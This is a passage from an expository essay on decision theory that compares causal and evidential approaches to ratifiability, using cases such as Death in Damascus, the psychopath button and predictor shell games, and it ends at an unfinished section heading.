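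An agent could believe otherwise. Suppose she knows that she has the wish, so her credence in the gene is 0.8, and she thinks she is equally likely to decide to smoke or to refrain. She also believes that a third of the carriers who decide to refrain end up smoking, and that everyone else does what they decide. Her credence in the gene is then 0.84 if she smokes and 0.73 if she refrains. EDT narrowly favours refraining, which has an expected value of about −7.3, compared with −7.4 for smoking. Yet smoking is still better by 1 whether or not she has the gene.

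Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended the premise in 1986. They argued that an agent who treats her problem as one for rational decision should not also believe that her act will be made to fit the correlation however she deliberates. They allowed that CDT may do better when slips partly enforce the correlation, but only to the extent that standards of rational choice do not apply there.

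Armendt agrees that deliberation would have little point if the agent could end up doing only one thing. But slips can be lopsided without being nearly that common. In the example above, two thirds of the carriers who decide to refrain do refrain, so the agent has good reason to deliberate. Armendt also doubts that the appropriateness of rational standards comes in degrees. Even if it does, he says, EDT gives bad advice in problems where those standards are to some degree appropriate. Eells and Sober have shown at most that the advice is only slightly bad when slips are slightly lopsided.

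### Does CDT need the same help?

In a paper for the 1984 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Eells compared three kinds of metatickle defence. He found weaknesses in all three but thought one was stronger than the others. He did not conclude that philosophers should switch to CDT, because he had an example in which CDT also seemed to need a metatickle defence.

Armendt discusses a simpler version from a later paper by Eells and Harper. An agent must choose A, B or C, and a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C.

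| | The predictor forecast C | The predictor forecast that she would not choose C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If p is her credence that the predictor forecast C, the causal formula gives 1 + 4p for A, 3 − p for B and 2 + 2p for C. It recommends B when p is below 1/3, C when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when p is above 1/2. But if she supposes she has chosen A, she becomes nearly certain that the predictor did not forecast C, and B looks better. If she supposes she has chosen C, she becomes nearly certain that he did forecast it, and A looks better. Only B still looks best if she supposes she has chosen it. Eells and Harper therefore took B to be the right answer and faulted CDT for sometimes recommending A or C.

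Armendt thinks CDT's initial recommendation is right. If the agent's credence makes A or C best, she should choose it. She might learn something from watching herself deliberate and change her mind, but she can apply CDT to the new information too, so the rule needs no addition. Nor is it a defect in CDT that an agent who has learned from her deliberation chooses differently from one who hasn't.

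Allowing her to learn meets part of Eells's complaint. Suppose p starts at 0.6, which gives A an expected value of 3.4. An agent who notices that she is about to choose A should now expect much less, since people who choose A nearly always get 1. But learning may not lead her to B. Because the predictor is so accurate, p is about equal to her credence that she will choose C. If she adjusts in small steps, she leans towards A until p drops below 1/2, then back towards C, and settles where A and C both have an expected value of 3, compared with 2.5 for B. If she becomes nearly certain of choosing A as soon as she leans towards it, p falls almost to zero at once, and B then has the highest expected value. Armendt does not work through these possibilities, but he says that the outcome depends on such details and sees no reason to expect B every time.

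Armendt rejects the remaining claim, that a correct choice must be ratifiable whenever some ratifiable act is available. He finds it pleasant when the best choice is also ratifiable, but denies that ratifiability makes a choice correct. He admits that his disagreement with Eells and Harper seems to come down to a clash of intuitions. Eells and Harper also disagreed with each other about whether CDT should screen out unratifiable acts. Eells considered this in the 1984 paper but rejected it in favour of metatickles. Harper, commenting on that paper, argued that the screening was workable and preferable to relying on metatickles.

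## How did Harper add ratifiability to causal decision theory?

In the example that Eells and Harper used against CDT, the agent could at least settle on B. In other problems she can't settle on any act, because whichever one she decides on, another then looks better. Harper and Gibbard described such a problem in their 1978 paper on CDT. In the mid-1980s Harper proposed that causal theorists deal with it by letting the agent choose by chance if she wishes, and by applying CDT only to ratifiable acts.

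### Death in Damascus

Philosophers call Gibbard and Harper's problem *Death in Damascus*, after an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper knew the story from a play by Somerset Maugham, but according to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), versions of it go back to the ninth century and probably further.

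Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. Someone draws it up weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions, and it names one city for the next day. The man dies if and only if he is in that city. He knows all this, so he would take being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

Suppose that survival is worth 1 to him and death 0, and that the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city people choose. Nothing he does now can change the book. If he decides on Aleppo, he becomes 99% confident that the book names Aleppo, and with that credence held fixed, staying in Damascus looks far better:

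| | He stays in Damascus | He goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| He has decided on Damascus | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| He has decided on Aleppo | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither city is ratifiable. This is decision instability, where once the agent decides on any available act, some other act looks better. Newcomb's problem is stable because two-boxing is ratifiable.

Thinking longer does not help the man either. If he leans towards Damascus with a credence of 0.6, his credence that the book names Damascus is 0.598. Aleppo is then worth 0.598 and Damascus 0.402, so he starts to lean the other way. Harper points out that in Skyrms's models of deliberation such a man never commits to either city. He ends up evenly divided, with both cities worth 0.5.

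EDT avoids this problem. It gives each city a value of 0.01, so the two bad options tie. Harper also considers a version in which staying in Damascus would let the man visit his mother, which adds 0.05 to the value of staying in the units used here. EDT then recommends Damascus, which has a value of 0.06 compared with 0.01 for Aleppo. Under CDT, Damascus still looks worse than Aleppo as soon as he decides to stay. The philosopher Reed Richter argued that this showed EDT was clearly superior.

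### Harper's rule

Harper made his proposal in *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985), his published comments on Eells's 1984 conference paper, and restated it in his 1986 paper. The proposal keeps Jeffrey's two stages but uses the causal formula at both. The agent first rules out the acts that fail the causal version of the ratifiability condition. She then ranks the rest by their ordinary causal expected utility, calculated without supposing that she has decided on any act.

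Harper acknowledged that the first stage is radical, because it can exclude the act that CDT ranks highest. He justified it by arguing that an agent who commits herself to an unratifiable act gives herself evidence that the commitment is irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes adding such a constraint to CDT as a popular response in the early 1980s.

If the man in Damascus can only choose a city, the rule leaves him with no options. Harper therefore counts mixed acts among the options, such as tossing a fair coin to choose the city. He assumes that Death can predict that the man will use the coin but not how it will land. Once the man has decided to toss it, he thinks the book equally likely to name either city. Staying, going and tossing the coin are then each worth 0.5. Since no option is better than tossing, tossing is ratifiable. The result of the toss doesn't change this,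 because he learns nothing from it about which city the book names.

The coin has to be fair. If it gave Damascus a 60% chance, he would think the book more likely to name Damascus, so going straight to Aleppo would be worth 0.598, compared with about 0.48 for tossing the coin. With a fair coin he can expect 0.5, compared with 0.01 after deciding on a city.

Harper suggests that the man may not need a coin. If his reasoning leaves him evenly divided and he then acts on a whim, he is equally likely to go either way, so his own mind takes the place of the coin. This works only if Death is no better at predicting whims than coin tosses, which is a large assumption because Death nearly always predicts people's choices correctly.

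Harper used mixed acts to answer another of Richter's examples. You and a partner each choose between two options. If you both take the first, you each get 10. If you choose differently, you each get 100, and if you both take the second, you each lose 1,000. You expect your partner to do whatever you do. Richter thought you should obviously take the first option, but it is unratifiable, because once you have decided on it, you expect your partner to take it too, and the second option would then get you 100.

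Harper recommends using a chance device that picks the first option with a probability of about 0.924. If your partner uses the same odds, both options are worth 16.8 to you, so the mixed act is ratifiable. It is also worth more than the 10 you would get from Richter's answer. The evidential formula ranks it higher too, if you are confident that your partner will copy your odds but use a separate device. Richter's example therefore gives EDT no advantage once mixed acts are available.

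The shell game, which Harper takes from Skyrms, shows how much his rule depends on them. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps what is under it. A very good predictor has placed the money as follows:

| | Shell 1 predicted | Shell 2 predicted | Shell 3 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| She picks shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| She picks shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

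If she decides on shell 2, she expects to find $100 under shell 3, and if she decides on shell 3, she expects $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, so without mixed acts she would have to choose it under Harper's rule and get ten cents. But suppose she picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and thinks those are also the probabilities that each shell was predicted. Shells 2 and 3 then each have an expected value of $73.33, shell 1 is worth nothing, and the mixed act is ratifiable. If she began by thinking the three predictions equally likely, the mixed act also comes out ahead at the second stage, with an expected value of $60 against about three cents for shell 1.

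### Ratifiable acts as equilibria

Harper didn't find the need for chance devices strange, because game theory also requires them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. If Death is a player who wants to find the man, they have no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the man is sure to stay in Damascus, Death does best to look there, but then the man does best to leave. If each decides by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy.

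The causal version of ratifiability follows the reasoning that players use in such games. A player supposes that she will choose a certain act and works out how an opponent who anticipated it would respond. She then holds that response fixed and asks whether she could do better. In one of Harper's games, the first number is her payoff and the second is her opponent's:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
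|---|---|---|
| She plays top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| She plays bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

If she expects her opponent to play the best response to whatever she does, she expects left when she plays top and right when she plays bottom. EDT therefore recommends top, which would give her 3, over bottom, which would give her 2. But if her opponent is going to play left, she would get 10 from bottom, so top is not ratifiable. Bottom is ratifiable, and the game's only equilibrium is for her to play bottom and her opponent to play right.

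Skyrms finds the same connection in a 1987 result by the economist Robert Aumann. Suppose each player is about to receive private information and has the self-knowledge that Skyrms assumed for a single agent, so she is already certain that she will perform a ratifiable act. If someone privately told her which act it would be, she would have no reason to switch.

Players in this position are in what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. For example, two drivers obeying a traffic light at a crossing each see a signal, infer what the other will do, and have no reason to disobey. If the players also have the same credences and already know what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

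The mathematician John Nash proved in 1951 that such equilibria always exist in finite games if players may use mixed strategies. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves a similar theorem for ratifiable acts. A problem with finitely many states and pure acts always has a ratifiable act, pure or mixed, if two conditions hold:

- Randomizing costs nothing. In each state, a mixed act gives the outcomes of its pure acts with the set probabilities, and nothing else.
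- Randomizing is not evidence in its own right. The agent's credence in a state given a mixed act is the average of her credences given the pure acts, weighted by the set probabilities.

The case of two acts shows why. If one of them is ratifiable, there is nothing to prove. If neither is, then Aleppo looks better given a decision for Damascus, and Damascus looks better given a decision for Aleppo. As the man considers chance devices that favour Aleppo more and more, the difference in value between the cities changes smoothly from one sign to the other. It must therefore be zero at some odds, and the device with those odds is ratifiable. For more than two acts, Halpern uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist.

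The second condition is a substantial assumption, and Harper's own examples do not all fit it. In the version with the mother, he recommends a fair coin because it guarantees the man an expected 0.525 whichever city is in the book. Under Halpern's condition, a man who decided to toss a fair coin would think the two cities equally likely to be in the book, and staying outright would be worth more, at 0.55. The ratifiable device would give Damascus a chance of about 53%. The fair coin is ratifiable only if the man's credence that Damascus is in the book is 0.525. He could reasonably believe this if Death were an opponent choosing his own odds. An agent therefore needs a view about how the predictor treats mixed acts before she can work out which are ratifiable.

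A decision problem can also have several ratifiable acts, just as a game can have several equilibria. In Skyrms's example, a demon pays the agent 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2, but only if he predicted that act, and both acts are ratifiable. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that the second stage of Harper's rule may then pick the worse act. If the agent is more than two thirds confident at the last moment that the demon predicted Act 1, the rule recommends Act 1, although deciding on Act 2 would have made her expect 2. Weirich argues that her last-moment credences are out of date because they leave out the evidence that her decision would give her.

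A causal theorist need not accept this. If the demon has already prepared for Act 1, she will get nothing from Act 2, no matter how good a sign choosing it would have been. But Weirich assumes an ideal agent who thinks instantly, and it is hard to see how such an agent would have come to expect to choose the worse act.

### When a new option changes the choice

Under the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option that the agent does not choose should not change her choice among the rest. For example, someone who prefers chicken to fish should not switch to fish on learning that steak is also available. Eells and Harper discussed how this principle relates to ratifiability in their 1991 paper, *Ratifiability, Game Theory, and the Principle of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*.

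The two can conflict. Suppose a reliable predictor has forecast an agent's choice, and her payoffs are these:

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| She does B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| She does C | 6 | 0 | −10 |

At first only A and B are available, and she thinks the predictor is equally likely to have forecast either one. Both are ratifiable. A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 1.5, so Harper's rule recommends A. Then C becomes available. If she decides on A, C looks better by 1, so A is no longer ratifiable. C isn't ratifiable either, since after deciding on it she expects to lose 10. If she has no chance device, B is the only ratifiable option left. Adding C, which she doesn't take, has moved her from A to B, and she now expects 3 instead of 5.

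One can defend this by denying that C is irrelevant. Whether A is ratifiable depends on what else the agent could do after deciding on A, and C is one of those options. Similarly, giving a player a new strategy can destroy an equilibrium even if she does not use that strategy in any remaining equilibrium.

Mixed acts remove the conflict in this example. Suppose she does A with probability 10/11 and C with probability 1/11, and her credences about the forecast match those odds. A and C are then worth about 4.5 each and B is worth nothing, so this mixed act is ratifiable. If her credence is split evenly between forecasts of A and B, the mixed act also beats B at the second stage, by about 2.5 to 1.5. She ends up with an option she did not have before, which the principle allows.

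But this repair fails if we change one payoff so that B pays 100 when the predictor forecast C. Any mixed act that gives C enough weight to make A and C equally good then makes B better than both. As a result, B is the only ratifiable act, pure or mixed, when C is available, while A is still chosen when C is unavailable.

Dropping the ratifiability condition would restore the principle here, provided that the new option doesn't change her credences, because the causal formula values each act separately. But this is not obviously an improvement. If her credence is split evenly between forecasts of A and B, the formula gives C a value of 3 and recommends it, although people who choose C nearly always lose 10.

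### When the agent cannot use a coin

Harper's solution fails if the agent has no chance device whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Weirich supposes that the world is deterministic, or that randomizing carries a heavy penalty. Then the only ratifiable act in the shell game is the one that pays ten cents, and in Death in Damascus no act is ratifiable.

Weirich had already described a Death in 1985 against whom a chance device doesn't help. If this Death knows that the man has used one, he interrupts his other appointments and finds the man wherever he is. Halpern's version has a red box and a blue box, with $1,000 in one of them. If the predictor expects the agent to choose one colour, he puts the money in the other, but if he expects her to randomize, he puts it in the red box. Once she has decided to use any chance device, taking the red box looks better. Once she has decided on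 either colour, the other looks better. Randomizing carries no penalty here, but it is evidence about where the money is, so Halpern's second condition fails and no act is ratifiable.

Suppose that tossing the coin costs the man in Damascus 0.01. If he decides to toss it, he thinks the book equally likely to name either city, so going to one of them without tossing is worth 0.5 and tossing is worth 0.49. Tossing is therefore not ratifiable, and the same is true for any fee above zero. Yet he can expect 0.49 if he pays for the toss and only 0.01 if he decides on a city. Halpern credits Richter with the general point that ratifiable acts may not exist when randomizing has a cost.

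Harper called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for CDT to make no recommendation in them. Halpern disagrees, at least about cases with a fee for randomizing, because randomizing takes people mental effort. He and Rafael Pass used rock-paper-scissors to show that game theory has the same difficulty. In the usual equilibrium, each player chooses each move a third of the time, but if there is any fee for randomizing, however small, no equilibrium exists. A player who randomizes could always do better by playing the best reply to her opponent's most likely move and saving the fee, but if neither player randomizes, at least one of them would want to change her move.

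Armendt is more sympathetic to Harper. He thinks tossing a coin may well be a good idea, and he points out that a problem that forbids or penalizes mixed acts restricts the agent's options from outside. But he also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. This warning seems right, because someone with no coin and an hour to leave the city still has to do something, and a rule's failure to recommend an act doesn't show that his decision problem is defective.

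Weirich's own rule gives advice in these cases by relaxing the first stage. It excludes an act only if another act looks better once the agent supposes she has decided on the first, and no series of further switches, each at least as good as staying put, would lead her back to the first act. In Newcomb's problem this excludes one-boxing, since an agent who switches to two boxes has no reason to switch back. In the version of Death in Damascus with the mother, switching leads from Damascus to Aleppo and back, so neither city is excluded. The agent then picks the remaining act from which she expects the most, supposing she performs it. The man stays in Damascus, and the agent in the shell game takes shell 3 and expects $20.

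This rule permits at least one act in every problem with finitely many acts. To guarantee this, Weirich has to permit some unratifiable acts, and he chooses among them by what they indicate as well as what they cause, which is the kind of reasoning CDT was meant to replace. Halpern prefers to follow Joyce and keep CDT as it is. On that view, an agent should follow the causal formula even if she will regret it afterwards.

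## Should every rational choice have to be ratifiable?

In Death in Damascus the two cities are about equally bad, so it does little harm if a decision rule gives no firm recommendation between them. The lack of one is harder to defend when one of the unstable acts looks far worse than the other. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) described cases of this kind, and its publication in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007 revived the question of whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

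### The psychopath button

In Egan's best-known case, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to him, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Suppose that surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death is worth −100, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. He is 5% confident that he is a psychopath. His choice will not change whether he is one, so the causal formula uses that 5%, and pressing is worth (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −100) = 4.5. CDT therefore favours pressing.

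But pressing would be strong evidence about Paul himself. If it would raise his credence that he is a psychopath to 90%, then pressing is worth (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × −100) = −89 once he has decided on it. Refraining would be weak evidence the other way. If it would lower his credence to 3%, pressing is worth 6.7 once he has decided to refrain. (These figures are consistent only if he starts out almost sure that he won't press, with a credence of about 2.3% that he will.)

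| | He presses | He refrains |
|---|---|---|
| He has decided to press | −89 | 0 |
| He has decided to refrain | 6.7 | 0 |

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press. More generally, he holds that someone with two options should not choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He applies this to a time traveller who wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria, either by smuggling it out beforehand or by trying to prevent the fire. She has good equipment and plenty of helpers, so she thinks she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire. But she knows the fire happened, so she also knows that any attempt will fail. CDT can still favour the attempt, because its formula doesn't use what she would believe if she learned that she had made it.

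Egan says nearly everyone agrees with his verdict about the button. He admits that some people don't share his verdict on another case, in which a would-be assassin suspects that a brain lesion both makes people shoot and spoils their aim. *Egan and Agents*, a defence of a modified EDT, also reports broad agreement about the button, based on informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory. This evidence is thin, but opinion does seem less divided about the button than about Newcomb's problem.

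Arif Ahmed, who favours taking one box, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about the button too. Someone who is sure that Paul should not press could accept this and conclude that CDT is wrong about both. A ratifiability requirement lets causal theorists treat the cases differently. A chooser who has decided on two boxes still prefers two boxes, whereas Paul no longer prefers pressing once he has decided to press. This is a good reason to want the requirement, since it gives causal grounds for ruling out pressing while still allowing two-boxing.

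Refraining also fails the requirement. Once Paul has decided to refrain, pressing looks better by 6.7. Egan's own principle has a similar problem if read strictly, because by then Paul is 97% confident that pressing would turn out better. Egan notes that the verdict in a given case depends on the payoffs. Here pressing falls short of its alternative by 89 and refraining by only 6.7, but an all-or-nothing requirement makes no allowance for the size of the shortfall. If no act passes, Harper's rule recommends nothing, and a rule that falls back on the ordinary causal formula recommends pressing.

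### Using the credences one will have

Paul might try the simpler approach of keeping the causal formula but evaluating each act with the credences he would have after choosing it. Pressing would then have a value of −89 and refraining a value of 0. This seems to be supported by Jeffrey's advice to choose for the person one expects to be after choosing, and by the general idea that better-informed credences are better guides.

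Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that this repair turns CDT into EDT. In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, the weight on a state S is the agent's credence in the counterfactual "if I were to do A, S would come about", written A □→ S. The repair replaces this weight with her credence in the same counterfactual given that she does A:

Cr(A □→ S | A) = Cr((A □→ S) & A) ÷ Cr(A)

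Gibbard and Harper's assumptions imply that if she does A, the counterfactual is true exactly when S is true. So "(A □→ S) & A" is true in just the same circumstances as "S & A", and

Cr((A □→ S) & A) ÷ Cr(A) = Cr(S & A) ÷ Cr(A) = Cr(S | A)

The last term is the weight that EDT uses. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is 0.99 confident that she would get the million by taking one box, given that she takes one box, and 0.01 confident that she would get it by taking both, given that she takes both. The repair that stops Paul from pressing the button therefore also recommends one-boxing, which Egan thinks is wrong. Mohajeri (2023) reaches a parallel conclusion in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*.

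Gibbard and Harper's version assumes that for every act there is a fact about what would happen if the agent performed it. Lewis rejected this. If a fair coin is never flipped, it seems arbitrary to say that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. He used counterfactuals about chances instead, such as "if I were to flip the coin, the chance of heads would be one half". Fusco proves that the collapse happens here too. Once the agent takes her act as given, her credences in these counterfactuals match her credences about what the chances actually are.

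Causal theorists could welcome the result. If Egan's argument amounts to an appeal to evidential reasoning, they already have reasons to reject it. Fusco prefers a different reply, which she only sketches. She doubts that learning always works by conditionalization, the standard rule on which an agent's new credence in a claim is her old credence in it given what she has learned. Someone with zero credence in rain who learns that it might rain should raise that credence, but conditionalization can't raise a credence from zero. Fusco suggests that accepting a counterfactual about chances may be like accepting a "might" claim. If so, the collapse proof would rest on the wrong account of how agents come to accept such counterfactuals.

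The test of ratifiability survives her proof, because the proof covers only an agent's credences about the act she takes as given. The test also depends on her credences about what some other act B would bring about, given that she does A. If the chooser in Newcomb's problem supposes that she takes one box, she is 99% confident that taking both would have got her $1,001,000. If she supposes that she takes both, she is only 1% confident of getting that much. Comparing acts under the same supposition keeps the causal question separate from the evidential one. But any rule that then chooses among the ratifiable acts by how much the agent expects from each once she has chosen it loses this separation, because that second stage is EDT applied to a shorter list.

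### When the only ratifiable act is a bad one

Egan's 2007 paper also argued against choosing only among ratifiable acts. In the example, Susan can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to do better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars. Both groups would do worst by not smoking, but non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act. But if Susan is nearly certain that she will smoke one or the other, she has good reason to think that not smoking would be her worst option.

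Her problem has the same structure as Skyrms's shell game. Spencer and Wells use a version of the game in *Why Take Both Boxes?* in which shell J holds $1 if the predictor forecast J, and nothing otherwise. Shells K and L are both empty if he forecast J. If he forecast K, K holds $9 and L holds $10, and if he forecast L, the amounts are reversed. Only J is ratifiable. An agent who is confident that she won't choose J thinks it is empty, but if rational choices must be ratifiable, she has to choose it.

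Spencer and Wells think this example refutes even the milder form of the requirement, which permits unratifiable acts when no act is ratifiable. The milder form still treats any ratifiable act as better than every unratifiable one, however low its payoff. They object that being ratifiable doesn't make an act any more worth choosing. Harper could again answer that the agent should randomize between the two better shells, but that helps only if she has a chance device.

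Spencer and Wells also describe a problem in which the act that seems right is not ratifiable. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes so as to thwart her:

| | Frustrater forecast box A | Frustrater forecast box B | Frustrater forecast the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
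| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes always hold $100 between them, so their causal expected utilities add up to 100. At least one is therefore worth 50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But whichever box she takes, she can expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells conclude that she ought to take the envelope. The envelope isn't ratifiable, because once she has decided on it, each box is worth 50. Neither box is ratifiable either. Spencer and Wells assume that she can't randomize, perhaps because the Frustrater would detect it and punish her severely.

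They give a realistic case with the same structure. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which one is faster varies from day to day. She thinks commuters reason alike, so whichever highway she picks is probably the crowded one. Taking the ferry seems sensible, even though one of the highways is certain to be faster.

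In another variant, the agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. Each button opens the box of the same colour. The predictor puts $100 in the box she expects the agent not to open. She is right 90% of the time about people who press with the right hand, but only 50% about those who use the left. Using the right hand earns an extra $5.

An agent who presses with her right hand can expect $15, and one who presses with her left can expect $50. But whatever is in the boxes, pressing a button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left. Spencer and Wells say that the agent should still use her left hand, which means choosing a dominated act even though she cannot influence what the boxes contain. Most causal theorists would refuse to make that choice, and it looks very much like taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

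Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, draw two distinctions between Newcomb's problem and the two-button case. One-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that already contain a million dollars, whereas right-handers and left-handers all choose in rooms that contain $105, so left-handers' success can't be due to richer surroundings. They consider the second distinction, which is about guidance, more important. A two-boxer can know both what she will do and that it maximizes causal expected utility, but someone facing the two buttons can't know both, because settling on an act makes a different one look better.

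From this they develop a replacement for the ratifiability requirement. An agent has "stable access" to a quantity if she can know that a particular option maximizes it, and could still know this after learning that she takes that option. She is required to maximize causal expected utility only when she has stable access to it. In Newcomb's problem she does, so she should take both boxes. With the button, Paul doesn't, so the fact that pressing maximizes causal expected utility is no reason for him to press. For unstable cases they suggest maximizing the quantity that includes the most causal detail among those to which the agent has stable access. If that quantity is evidential value for Paul, he should refrain.

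The left-hand verdict is the hardest part of this view to accept. As the agent presses the white button with her left hand, she is certain that pressing it with her right hand would have got her $5 more. She may have no stable way of finding her best option, but she can identify one that is better than the one she is taking.

### Deliberating to equilibrium

Most repairs try to stop Paul from pressing while still recommending two boxes in Newcomb's problem, a recommendation that *Tournament Decision Theory* describes as a major attraction of CDT. The most conservative ones keep the causal formula but require Paul to think longer before applying it. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, Paul first sees that pressing is worth 4.5 and becomes slightly more confident that he will press. This is evidence that he is a psychopath, so the value of pressing falls. He keeps revising his confidence until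 neither act looks better.

With the figures above, pressing is worth 0 when Paul's credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11, or about 9.1%. This happens when he is 7% confident that he will press. If he were any more confident of pressing, refraining would look better and his confidence would fall back.

Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a rational agent should end deliberation in such a state, and he treated the state itself as a mixed decision. On this view Paul should settle on a mixture that leans heavily towards refraining, rather than decide to press or decide to refrain. If a chance device settles what he does, the mixture is worth 0, the same as refraining. But if his character settles it, so that 90% of the people who end up pressing from this state are psychopaths, the mixture has a 7% chance of leading to an act worth −89 on average. Its total value is then about −6.2,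 so Paul would do better to refrain.

Schwarz also denies that CDT tells a rational agent to decide to press. In his view, Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Ahmed treats this as an alternative to CDT and argues that it is untenable.

Schwarz gives a fuller defence of indecision in *Back to ratificationism?*, using the white and black boxes described earlier. If the predictor forecasts black, the black box contains $2 and the white one $1,000,000. EDT recommends black, because people who choose black can expect $2 and people who choose white only $1. But an agent about to take the black box is nearly certain that the white one holds a million, and she knows that anyone who had looked inside would tell her to take it. If she decides on white instead, she can expect black to hold $999 more. Schwarz concludes that she ought to stay undecided.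 If she leans towards white with a credence of about 99.9%, and the predictor's forecasts match those odds, each box is worth about $999 to her.

Schwarz then asks what an agent's options are. Someone who decides to go to Aleppo has to hire a horse and may never arrive, so he finds it plausible that she is evaluating the decision to go rather than the journey. If decisions are options, states of indecision can be options too. Cases like the white and black boxes then have a ratifiable option, so the ratifiability requirement no longer leaves the agent without advice. It also no longer forces bad choices in cases like the shell game, because indecision between the two good shells is also ratifiable. Schwarz isn't entirely convinced, since someone could be punished for indecision or could dislike leaving things open.

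Bales (2020) also defends CDT by asking what an agent chooses between. He argues that Egan's objection fails if the agent chooses between intentions, given a popular account of intention that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman.

Joyce reaches equilibrium in the same way but describes the result differently. He thinks Paul must not act on the initial 4.5, because Paul has not yet used evidence about himself that he can get just by thinking. Once Paul has used it, the two acts are equally good and he may pick either. If he picks pressing, he will regret it as soon as he learns what he has chosen. Joyce thinks this regret doesn't make the choice irrational, because Paul chose well given his beliefs at the time.

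This view keeps CDT intact and needs no chance device, but it permits pressing, which Egan's readers found absurd. Joyce's defender can reply that a 9.1% risk of death is worth taking at these stakes, and that people who recoil are imagining a Paul who already thinks he is probably a psychopath. The reply is reasonable about Paul's beliefs at equilibrium, but less reassuring about the choice itself. Although the two acts are supposedly equal, Paul can foresee that pressing will make him expect to die, while not pressing will leave him only mildly sorry.

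### Loosening the requirement

In 2011, Johan Gustafsson defended ratifiability against Egan with a new version of the requirement. It was meant to give the intuitive verdicts on the ordinary smoking case, the button (where the intuitive verdict is to refrain from pressing) and Susan's three options.

A looser requirement, such as Weirich's earlier rule, can achieve this. The rule does not exclude an unratifiable act if further switches would lead the agent back to it. Paul would switch from pressing to refraining and from refraining to pressing, so the rule excludes neither act. He then chooses to refrain because he expects more from refraining, supposing that he refrains, than from pressing, supposing that he presses.

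The rule also permits the envelope, because someone who had decided on box A would gain by switching back to the envelope. The agent expects $40 from the envelope and almost nothing from either box, so she takes the envelope. She also presses the button with her left hand, as Spencer and Wells recommend. The drawback of comparing acts by their news value is that, with the white and black boxes, the rule recommends black for one extra dollar, although the agent then expects to leave a million behind.

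David James Barnett's proposal, which he calls graded ratifiability, avoids that result by counting how far an act falls short. With two options, the agent supposes that she has decided on one of them and subtracts the value of the other. She does the same for the second option and picks the act with the higher score:

| | First act | Its score | Second act | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | −$1,000 | Both boxes | +$1,000 |
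| The button | Press | −89 | Refrain | −6.7 |
| White and black boxes | White | −$999 | Black | −$999,998 |

Paul should refrain, because refraining is much closer to being ratifiable than pressing is. This fits the intuition about the button better than a plain requirement of ratifiability does, and it explains why refraining can seem right even though pressing would probably have turned out well.

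J. Dmitri Gallow draws a related distinction in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* between two kinds of news an act can carry. Taking one box is a sign that the chooser's circumstances are good, but it doesn't suggest that taking one box improves them. Pressing the button is a sign that pressing would do Paul great harm. Gallow's revision of CDT ignores the first kind of news and takes account of the second, so it favours taking both boxes and not pressing the button.

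Scores become harder to use when there are more than two options. One could score each act by comparing it with its best alternative. In the Frustrater's problem, the envelope then scores −10 and each box about −100, so the agent takes the envelope. But in the shell game, J scores +1 while K and L score −1 each, so she takes the shell with a dollar under it and gives up nine dollars.

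## Can causal decision theory advise against its own later use?

In the unstable cases, an agent's view of an act changes once she has decided on it. Because of this change, CDT may recommend against its own use for a later choice, as Maher (1990) showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose her first choice is a symptomatic act, which is evidence for a state that it does not cause. By the time she makes her second choice, she has taken that evidence into account. But the causal formula leaves it out when she evaluates the first choice, so she may expect to choose badly the second time, even though she will still be following CDT.

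### A ticket after Newcomb's problem

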